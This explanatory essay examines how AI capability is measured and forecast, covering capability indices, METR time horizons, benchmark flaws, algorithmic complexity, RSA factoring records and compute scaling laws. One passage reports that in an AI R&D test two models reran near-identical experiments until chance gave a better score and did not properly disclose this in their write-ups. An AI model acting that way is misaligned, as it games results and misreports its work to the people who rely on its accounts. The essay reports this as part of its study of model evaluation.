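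Comparing models of the same age is more informative, and the model that leads in one subject doesn't always lead in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate indices for the two subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This is only one pair of models, and the software gap is small. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had worked on. If it still ranked models in the familiar order, that would strongly support the deep explanation. Epoch suggests this test but points out that outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual for the models, because they don't know what the models were trained on.

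The present correlations are compatible with one underlying ability, many separate skills, or a mixture, but the expected effects of compute differ between them. If there is one underlying ability, compute that raises it should help even with tasks developers did not anticipate. If there are many separate skills, compute will track general capability only while developers spread their effort widely, and the correlation could disappear when their priorities change.

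### Capability measured in hours

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has the AI agent attempt the tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. The fitted formula is almost the same as the ECI's:

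log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β says how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The difference is that difficulty now comes from human working time, whereas the ECI infers it from the models' own scores.

If each doubling of task length halves an agent's odds of success, and its 50% horizon is four hours, it will succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour, and that figure matters more to anyone who needs reliable work.

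Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) estimated that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 27-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time on tasks of this kind that would take a skilled person 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours or can take over any job lasting three or four days.

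Long tasks are expensive to time, and in the version of the test that METR released in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. It estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported 27 hours could be anywhere between about 12 and 62. Such an error would not change the growth rate, because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the growth rate too.

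### What is left if the spacing means nothing

On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. In the ECI, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts for as much as going from 88% to 95%, but only because Epoch chose one S-shaped curve and applied the same shape to every benchmark. Other curves would fit about as well but space the models differently.

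Lewis accepts that changing the curve would not alter the broad findings, but is more worried about where the tests come from. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were releasing reasoning models built for such problems. A scale weighted towards what new models do best will make progress look faster.

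Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress had sped up on three: the ECI, the logarithm of the METR time horizon and an index of maths scores. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Lewis suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may contain the same distortion, since METR's longer tasks also seem to separate models more sharply than its short ones, so their agreement may not confirm the speed-up. Lewis doesn't consider this explanation proven. Epoch notes that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in maths and programming, so the speed-up may be real but not general.

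Hours have a true zero and equal steps, but equal steps in human working time may not be equal steps in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, which seems more reasonable. The ECI chart rises in a straight line and the time horizon chart curves steeply upwards, yet they show nearly the same thing. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and their conversion works out at roughly one doubling for every 4.5 ECI points. The question of which chart shows the true speed of progress may have no answer.

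A good deal survives even if one trusts only the order of the models:

| Claim | If only the order is trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Models with more compute tend to be more capable | Survives as a rank correlation |
| Adding compute to a fixed method raises capability | Survives |
| A new method matches an old model with a tenth of the compute | Survives, because it only requires knowing when two models are level |
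| Ten times the compute adds a certain number of ECI points | Holds for the index, but not for capability itself |
| Returns to compute are diminishing, or progress is speeding up | Fails, unless it refers to a particular test |

The third row covers many efficiency estimates, including some that use the ECI. Numerical claims about a particular test also remain valid. For example, the horizon on METR's tasks doubles every few months, whatever one thinks about capability. But even the order of models is not entirely reliable. GPT-6 Astra ranks above Claude Fable 5.1 on maths and below it on software, so their overall order depends on how many tests of each kind the index includes.

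### From test scores to finished work

SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source software, was for a time one of the standard tests of programming ability. A model proposes a fix, and automatic tests decide whether it works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, so high scores could come partly from memory. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which could lower scores.

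Even a change that passes fairly may be of little use to the software's owners. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the passing changes because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. SWE-bench Verified was also a poor guide to other measures of skill. When Ho and colleagues used it alone to predict time horizons, the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average.

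A machine can check much of the work in programming. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. In one of their projects, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents. Reinforcement learning's reliance on checkable answers could explain such a gap. It is harder to establish that the gap is growing, because that requires comparing the size of gains on two kinds of task, and the scales are least reliable for such comparisons.

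In October 2026, Epoch published a test of AI research ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026). Epoch gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip) and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, without internet access. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

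Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, add that Sol would have got 35% if its method had not slowed training, and that Sol seems to have copied earlier methods. They count Fable 5's result as no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. Newer models that apparently remembered the human method from their training data still didn't fully match it, so lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

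This test is demanding because it compares a model's attempt with a human method that had already worked well enough to be published, whereas many human attempts fail. It also covers only one problem. But unlike benchmark scores, it measures whether an agent can choose its own approach, notice when that approach isn't working, and produce a usable result.

Other results support this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI, on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.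 However, Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on checkable ones, and a pass mark that every model misses can hide a lot of improvement below it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between tests and practice is large and widening. Naam compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from internal work, all at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, though some of that may come from the conversion, since ECI scores predict horizons imperfectly even on METR's own tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This finding is more serious because forecasters who use compute as a predictor could correct for a constant gap.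 Four months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern lasts, a formula that predicts benchmark horizons from compute will increasingly overestimate how much work a model can finish.

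## Run-time complexity and what an agent can do

Computer scientists usually compare the speed of methods by their run-time complexity, which is how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Lower complexity sometimes means more ability, because a fast method can finish jobs that a slow one can't. But the measure leaves out much of what determines whether a particular machine finishes a particular job.

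### Steps, cases and constants

One way to check whether a list of n numbers contains a duplicate is to compare every pair, which takes about n²/2 comparisons. Another is to sort the list, which puts equal numbers next to each other and takes about n × log₂ n comparisons. For a million numbers, the first method takes 500 billion comparisons and the second takes 20 million. Computer scientists write the two growth rates as O(n²) and O(n log n), where the O means "at most this, up to a constant factor, once n is large enough". Because the notation ignores constant factors such as the half in n²/2, a method that took a trillion times n² steps would also be O(n²).

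Ignoring constant factors makes sense for theory, because they vary with the machine and the programming language, but they still affect how long users wait. A method that takes 1,000 × n steps on a list of n items scales better than one that takes n² steps, but it is slower on every list with fewer than a thousand items.

Complexity figures also usually describe the worst case, meaning the input of a given size that takes longest. Typical inputs can take far less time, so a forecast based on the worst case can badly underestimate a program's usefulness. In the satisfiability problem, for example, the task is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables makes a logical formula true. No known method is guaranteed to do much better than trying all 2ⁿ choices, which for a thousand variables is more than 10³⁰⁰. Yet engineers routinely use satisfiability programs on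 chip-design formulas with a million variables, because those formulas have structure that the programs exploit.

A problem's complexity depends on the best possible method for solving it, including methods nobody has found, rather than on the speed of the method an agent uses. It limits every agent equally, so it can't rank one above another. Agents differ in the methods they know, the hardware they run on and the cases they meet. They can also switch to an easier problem. Finding the shortest route through a thousand towns is very hard, but a delivery company is usually happy with a route a few per cent longer, which is much easier to find.

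### An exponent of 1.9992

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps, and decades of work had improved on it only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Many researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2, and they used this assumption as evidence that dozens of other problems were hard too.

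Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, proved the assumption false by giving a method with exponent 1.9992. They also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the ratio of the old step count to the new one is

(10⁹)² ÷ (10⁹)^1.9992 = (10⁹)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

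so the new method would save about 1.6% of the steps if the constant factors were equal. At a billion steps a second, the old method would take about 32 years and the new one would finish six months sooner. But the constant factors are far from equal, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call those of the new method "enormous". Even on a list of 10⁸⁰ numbers, the better exponent saves a factor of only 1.16, so a constant factor 16% larger would cancel it. Halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

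The saving is so small partly because of how the proof works. The new algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only a small share of the product's entries are needed. It breaks the multiplication into ever smaller ones and skips those that don't contribute to a needed entry. This lowers the exponent by about 0.0035. Converting a problem about triangles in networks into this form keeps half of the saving, and converting 3SUM into the triangle problem keeps half of what remains, which leaves about 0.0008. These conversions were designed to show that problems were hard, so their designers had little reason to preserve the size of a saving. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect better exponents to follow.

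People now know more about many problems because of the result, but they can't solve them any better in practice. Biologists, for example, compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules. The running-time exponent for this task has also fallen from 3 to 2.9995, which would save half a per cent of the time on a molecule with 10,000 parts, ignoring constant factors. For some other problems, such as finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, the result removed the old evidence that they are hard, but nobody has found a faster method.

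But finding the algorithm took a good deal of ability. An internal research model at Anthropic discovered it during a different task, which was to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The session used 16 million output tokens and no human input. The discovery is much stronger evidence of what the model can do than the algorithm's running time is.

### Optimal methods that never finish

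The gap between complexity and ability is even wider for methods that are provably as good as any other, up to a constant. One such method is Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs every possible program at once, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer. A program that is l bits long gets a share 2⁻ˡ of the running time, so if it solves the problem in t steps, including the check, Levin search needs at most about 2ˡ × t steps.

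The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search's run time grows at the same rate as the fastest program's. But a program of 1,000 bits, about as long as one line of text, runs 10³⁰¹ times slower inside Levin search than on its own.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to avoid most of this multiplication. Hutter's algorithm splits its time between three jobs. A tenth goes on listing every valid mathematical proof and picking out those which show that some program solves the problem within some time limit. Another tenth goes on calculating these limits for the case at hand. The other 80% goes on running whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit, for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps at a time. The total running time is at most

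5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where x is the particular case and t(x) is the time limit of any program that provably solves the problem. (The restriction to proven programs matters, because for some problems every program has a faster one and no fastest exists.) For large problems, Hutter's algorithm is therefore usually only about five times slower than the fastest method that anyone could ever prove correct.

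The problem is the constant c, which covers the search for the proof and doubles with every extra bit of proof length. For a proof of 10,000 bits, less than a page of text, c is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps. A machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than 10³⁶. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous" and warns that O notation can be "severely misleading", since it ignores constant factors even as large as 10⁴². He adds that other researchers have applied Levin search successfully "when handled with care", and hopes the same will be possible for his algorithm. As it stands, an agent that relied on the algorithm would not finish any well-defined problem in practice, even though its run time would have nearly the best possible growth rate on all of them.

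### Looking further ahead

Running time matters much more when an agent has to act before a deadline and can use any extra steps to choose better. A chess program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. A position offers about 35 moves, so looking one move further multiplies the number of positions to judge by about 35. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice, at best reduces that factor to about six. A program with ten times the compute can therefore search only one or two moves further, and its search depth grows with the logarithm of its compute.

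*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures how performance rose with compute in five fields. Its chess and Go results use Elo ratings, which predict a game's outcome from the difference between the players' ratings.

| Task | Change for ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | +242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
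| Go | +246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Forecasting temperature three days ahead | Average error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | +6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Finding oil (BP's exploratory offshore wells) | +43 percentage points in success rate, after removing the trend over time | 85% | 33 |

Elo ratings are a log-odds scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so 242 points multiply them by about four. A program with ten times the compute should score about 80% of the points against the same program with less compute. Each further tenfold increase should have the same effect, although draws and nearly perfect play must eventually shrink the gain.

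Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height gives them eight times as many to calculate. The US weather agency's error for three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in compute, reducing the error by one more degree would take a thousand times as much.

The high percentages need some caution because programs improved over the same decades as computers, so a fit of performance against compute attributes to compute some of the gains that came from programmers. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that such data would not normally establish cause. They rely instead on tests by engineers in each field, such as running the same weather model for twice as long to see whether the forecast improves. In chess, the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion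 Garry Kasparov in 1997, expected a machine ten times as fast to gain about 200 points. The effect of compute therefore seems real and not much smaller than the fitted one.

It is harder to believe that everything other than compute contributed only 12% of the progress in chess, as the chess figure might suggest. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop processor, while Deep Blue used far more computing power to reach that level several years later. Compute accounts for a lower percentage in Go partly because a new search method greatly improved Go programs in 2006.

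### Factoring with more hardware

An agent can sometimes reach a new goal without a better method. RSA encryption protects a message with a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the message. The company behind RSA published a series of such numbers as a challenge. The largest number factored by 2020 had 829 bits, and that record stood until Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, which Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored* on 3 September. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the help of Claude, as Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896*.

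No new mathematics was involved. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on AI chips (GPUs), according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The software uses a method called the general number field sieve, and the standard estimate of its work on a number N is

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring the 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring the 829-bit one. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks these records, lists about 2,700 core-years for the 2020 record (a core-year is one core of an ordinary processor running for a year) and about 30 GPU-years for Weis's. Weis's computation ran on up to 2,048 GPUs for ten days. If the formula is right, each GPU did the work of roughly 600 of the older cores.

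The method's complexity stayed the same while the achievement changed, so complexity alone would not have shown the event. Combined with information about the hardware, though, it predicts fairly well what can be achieved next. Starting from 896 bits, ten times the compute adds about 90 bits, so ability again rises with the logarithm of compute. The website estimates that a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times the work of Weis's, which is within reach of large companies. It estimates that a 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum for keys today, would take about 35 billion times the work of Weis's, but this extrapolation ignores limits such as memory.

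A better method can still help. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a more efficient way to factor 1,024-bit keys, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure. Shor's algorithm for quantum computers has by far the best growth rate but has achieved the least in practice. The largest number that quantum hardware has factored with it is 21, according to the same website.

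### One pass through a transformer

In the cases so far, an agent that takes more steps gets better results or solves larger problems. There are also theorems about problems that language models may be unable to solve at all with too few sequential steps.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, and a model uses the same number of them to choose each token whether the question is easy or hard. For example, given a row of five cups and a long list of swaps, a person would work out where each cup ends up by following the swaps one by one. A transformer that has to answer immediately must process the whole list in its fixed number of layers.

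Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of simple gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of that length. Keeping track of five cups through lists of swaps of any length is in TC⁰ only if two classes that most complexity theorists believe to be different are the same. If the classes do differ, every fixed transformer must fail in a single pass on some long enough list of swaps, however wide its layers are.

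Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The model reads every token it has written before choosing the next one, so it can record the cups' positions after each swap and only has to work out one swap at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how much different numbers of steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the cup problem for any list. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve when its number of steps is limited in the same way. These results assume small changes to the standard transformer design.

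In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) proved similar results and trained small transformers on tasks like the cup problem. Those with few layers did much better when they wrote out the steps.

A FLOP count does not distinguish parallel from sequential computation. A thousand passes in parallel use about as much compute as a thousand in sequence, but each pass can build on the previous result only when they run in sequence. Current reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps.

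The theorems are a limited guide to real models because they show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so a model with enough layers might handle every list its users give it. A model that can write and run a program could also avoid the problem, since ordinary software can easily track a million swaps.

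### Software against hardware

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared the past contributions of algorithms and hardware to progress in satisfiability, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. The gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. If those gains are measured on a logarithmic scale, then where hardware made a task a thousand times faster, software made it between 30 and a thousand times faster again. Grace warned that the data were often noisy. In most of these fields, improvement came in many small steps, with few sudden jumps.

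In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied 113 families of algorithms from textbooks and research papers. About half had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware in 18% of families for problems with a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

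An algorithm with a slower-growing step count saves more on larger problems. Going from n² to n log₂ n steps saves a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 33 million for a billion. Sherry and Thompson calculated speeds from growth rates and assumed that constant factors stayed the same, so their figures overstate the speed of any method with a large constant factor. They also studied problems with exact definitions. Grace's sample is closer to what AI systems do, but it is small and covers fields where people had kept records of progress, and these fields may not be typical.

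Both studies hold the task fixed and measure how much less computation it can take. Neither shows what people did with the computation saved. Even so, forecasts of ability based on hardware alone can be wrong, because the same machine can become many times more useful without any change to its hardware. Whether the methods for training AI models have improved as quickly is a separate question with its own evidence.

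### When the answer is not in the machine

An eavesdropper who intercepts an RSA message has enough information to read it, because the public number determines the two primes needed to decrypt it. The only obstacle is the running time required to find them. With a one-time pad, the sender combines the message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. Every message of that length is then consistent with the intercepted text, because some key would turn that message into that text. A machine with unlimited compute could list all the possible messages but would have no way to tell which one was sent.

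Most practical goals fall somewhere between these extremes. Small errors in a weather forecast's starting data grow quickly, so forecasters run the same model many times from slightly different starting points, which can take 50 to 100 times the compute. This shows them how uncertain the forecast is, but no amount of computation can replace the missing measurements. If errors doubled every two days, a forecast would need starting data 32 times as precise to stay equally accurate for ten more days.

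A task can also get harder as computers get faster. Thompson and colleagues found that BP's drilling success rate with a given amount of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year, as companies used up the easier places to drill. Since each tenfold increase in compute raised the rate by 43 points, BP would have had to roughly double its compute every year to keep the same success rate.

Slow experiments limit progress on other goals. Suppose a 100-week project spends 20 weeks on analysis and 80 on growing cells or following patients. If the analysis became a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over 80 weeks. A more capable agent might save 40 weeks by choosing its experiments well enough to need only half as many. Faster computation helps reduce the number of experiments only if the time it frees leads to better choices.

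Computation can sometimes replace an experiment. Biologists used to find the shape of a protein almost entirely by laboratory work, which could take months or years. Programs can now predict many of these shapes from a protein's sequence, but they depended on decades of slow experiments because they learned from shapes measured in laboratories.

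## Training compute as a predictor of capability

Extra training compute affects a model's exam score indirectly. It lowers the pretraining loss, which means the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. When the text so far is an exam question, the right answer should therefore become more probable. A scoring rule then turns the probabilities into marks. The relationship between compute and loss is very regular, but the relationships between loss and the right answer's probability, and between probabilities and marks, are less regular.

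### From compute to loss

The law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 can relate loss to compute alone. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted one with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = a / N^α + b / D^β + e

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. Researchers find the other five values by training many models of different sizes and measuring the loss of each. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little text. The constant e is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the next word can't always be predicted from the words before it.

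Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the model has to halve the text. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. A few lines of calculus show that, if the developer always chooses this split, the reducible part of the loss (everything except e) falls in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α + β))

If α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times the compute removes 29% of the reducible loss. A model with a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible, would improve to about 1.91. With equal exponents, the model and the text should also grow at the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that equal growth was roughly right. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, so developers who followed that advice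 got less from their compute than they could have.

The later work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now deliberately use far more. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. A smaller model trained for longer has a slightly higher loss than the best model the same compute could produce, but it takes less compute to run. So compute determines loss only among developers who divide it between model size and number of tokens in the same way and use similar data and methods.

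The prediction is good under those conditions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI made predictable scaling a large focus of its work on GPT-4. This supports claims (b) and (c) within one laboratory's training recipe, but only for loss.

### From loss to marks

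*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traces step by step how multiple-choice scores are calculated. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, which is the loss on that question with the sign reversed. The next step discards every continuation that is not a listed option and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer and earns one mark if correct and none otherwise.

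An invented question with four options shows what can go wrong:

| | Right answer | Most tempting wrong answer | Other two options together | Right answer's share of the four | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1 |
| Large model | 10% | 12% | 3% | 40% | 0 |

The large model assigns the right answer five times the probability that the smaller model does, as its lower loss might suggest, but it still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer rose even more. Predicting the score also requires knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes with compute.

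Schaeffer and colleagues found that the correlation between training compute and benchmark score depends on how answers are scored. They tested five families of open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between compute and score across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when they restricted the probabilities to the listed options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further, and the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, did not restore them. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

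These correlations are for single questions, but an exam score averages over many. If a model has an even chance on each of 1,000 independent questions, its score will typically be within a couple of percentage points of 50%, even though each answer is unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues mention earlier work in which pooling dozens of benchmarks gave clearer trends than individual tasks did. Compute is therefore a better guide to average performance across many tasks than to any particular skill, which makes it less useful for early warning of one dangerous ability. Averaging helps less when the errors are not independent, for example because larger models all choose the same kind of wrong answer.

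Steady improvement at each step of a long task can look like an ability that suddenly appears. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model must get every one right, and its errors are independent. With an error rate of 3% per step, it succeeds 5% of the time. Its success rate rises to 37% at a 1% error rate and 74% at 0.3%. Researchers have traced some of the "emergent" abilities in the literature to all-or-nothing scoring of this kind, or to tests with too few questions to detect small gains. A forecaster could in principle correct for the scoring if somebody had measured the error rate per step.

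### Within a family and across families

Another approach skips the loss and compares compute directly with benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families. A family here is a set of models that one developer built by much the same recipe at several sizes. They reduced scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming to a few underlying dimensions, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family, they modelled capability as

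S = θ × log C + ν

where θ is how much the family gains from each multiplication of compute and ν is its starting point. Both values differ between families. A straight line of this kind accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family whose compute they could work out.

This comes close to the experiment needed to test claim (b), since models in a family differ mainly in size and training text. But the 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a typical family has only three to five models. Suppose three models are equally spaced in log-compute and score 0, 1 and 3. The second step adds twice as much as the first, yet a straight line still accounts for 96% of the variation. Such a fit is good evidence that larger models in a family do better, but poor evidence that the next tenfold increase in compute will add as much as the last one did.

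Ruan and colleagues also predicted performance across model families, using models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's results on agent benchmarks. Programming scores were especially informative. The prediction used results on simpler benchmarks rather than compute, so the method can be applied to models whose training compute is unknown. Their most striking success therefore supports the view that abilities are correlated with each other, rather than the view that compute predicts them.

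Compute predicts capability less precisely across model families than within them. Among models mostly from 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Below that level, most models did little better than guessing. On MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a collection of competition problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase.

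Some individual models were far from these lines. Epoch's table lists DeepSeek-V2 at 10²⁴ FLOP with a GPQA Diamond score of 42%, and GPT-4 at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 33%. By the slope, GPT-4 should have been about 16 points ahead, but it was 9 points behind. The margins of error on the two scores are too small to explain this. DeepSeek-V2 came out 11 months after that version of GPT-4, and methods had improved in the meantime. The slopes therefore support claim (a) as a tendency, but the exceptions are large enough to matter when classifying a single model.

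### 809 models and one regression

The largest test of claim (a) is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They compared training compute with exam results for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The exam was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and they rescaled the scores so that pure guessing counts as zero. Their regression was

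log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

The period term has one value for each of three stretches of nine to twelve months, and captures improvements that reached every developer. The developer term has one value for each of ten large developers and for each group of smaller ones, and captures a developer's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

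With the other terms fixed, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scores 50% would rise to about 69%, and to about 83% after another tenfold increase. The 95% interval around 0.79 runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.2, so the first increase might raise the score to anywhere between 60% and 76%.

Mertens and colleagues also express the other terms as multiples of compute. The value for the last period is 0.69, which is equivalent to 0.69/0.79 of a tenfold increase in compute, or a factor of about 7.5. A developer using the methods of 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match the models of late 2024 and early 2025.

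The differences that remain after the regression accounts for developer and period are larger. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 10th percentile would need 41 times as much compute to match a model at the 90th percentile. The figure therefore describes models from the same company at about the same time. A factor of 41 is 1.6 tenfold steps, or 1.27 in log-odds, so if the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores about 78% with the same compute. The difference between two models from one developer can thus matter more than a tenfold difference in compute.

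The factor of 41 reflects errors in the compute figures as well as skill in training. It also reflects what each model was tuned for, since a model tuned for programming will look inefficient on an academic exam. Some apparent efficiency comes from compute that the formula does not count. Microsoft, for instance, comes out about 60 times as efficient as small developers, but its Phi models learned partly from synthetic text, and 6 × N × D leaves out the compute that other models used to write that text.

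### Why 32% and 88% can both be right

In a regression across the 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. The developer and the period together explain another 21%, and 47% remains unexplained. Yet from the same regression, Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period and 88% of the performance of the best model in the last.

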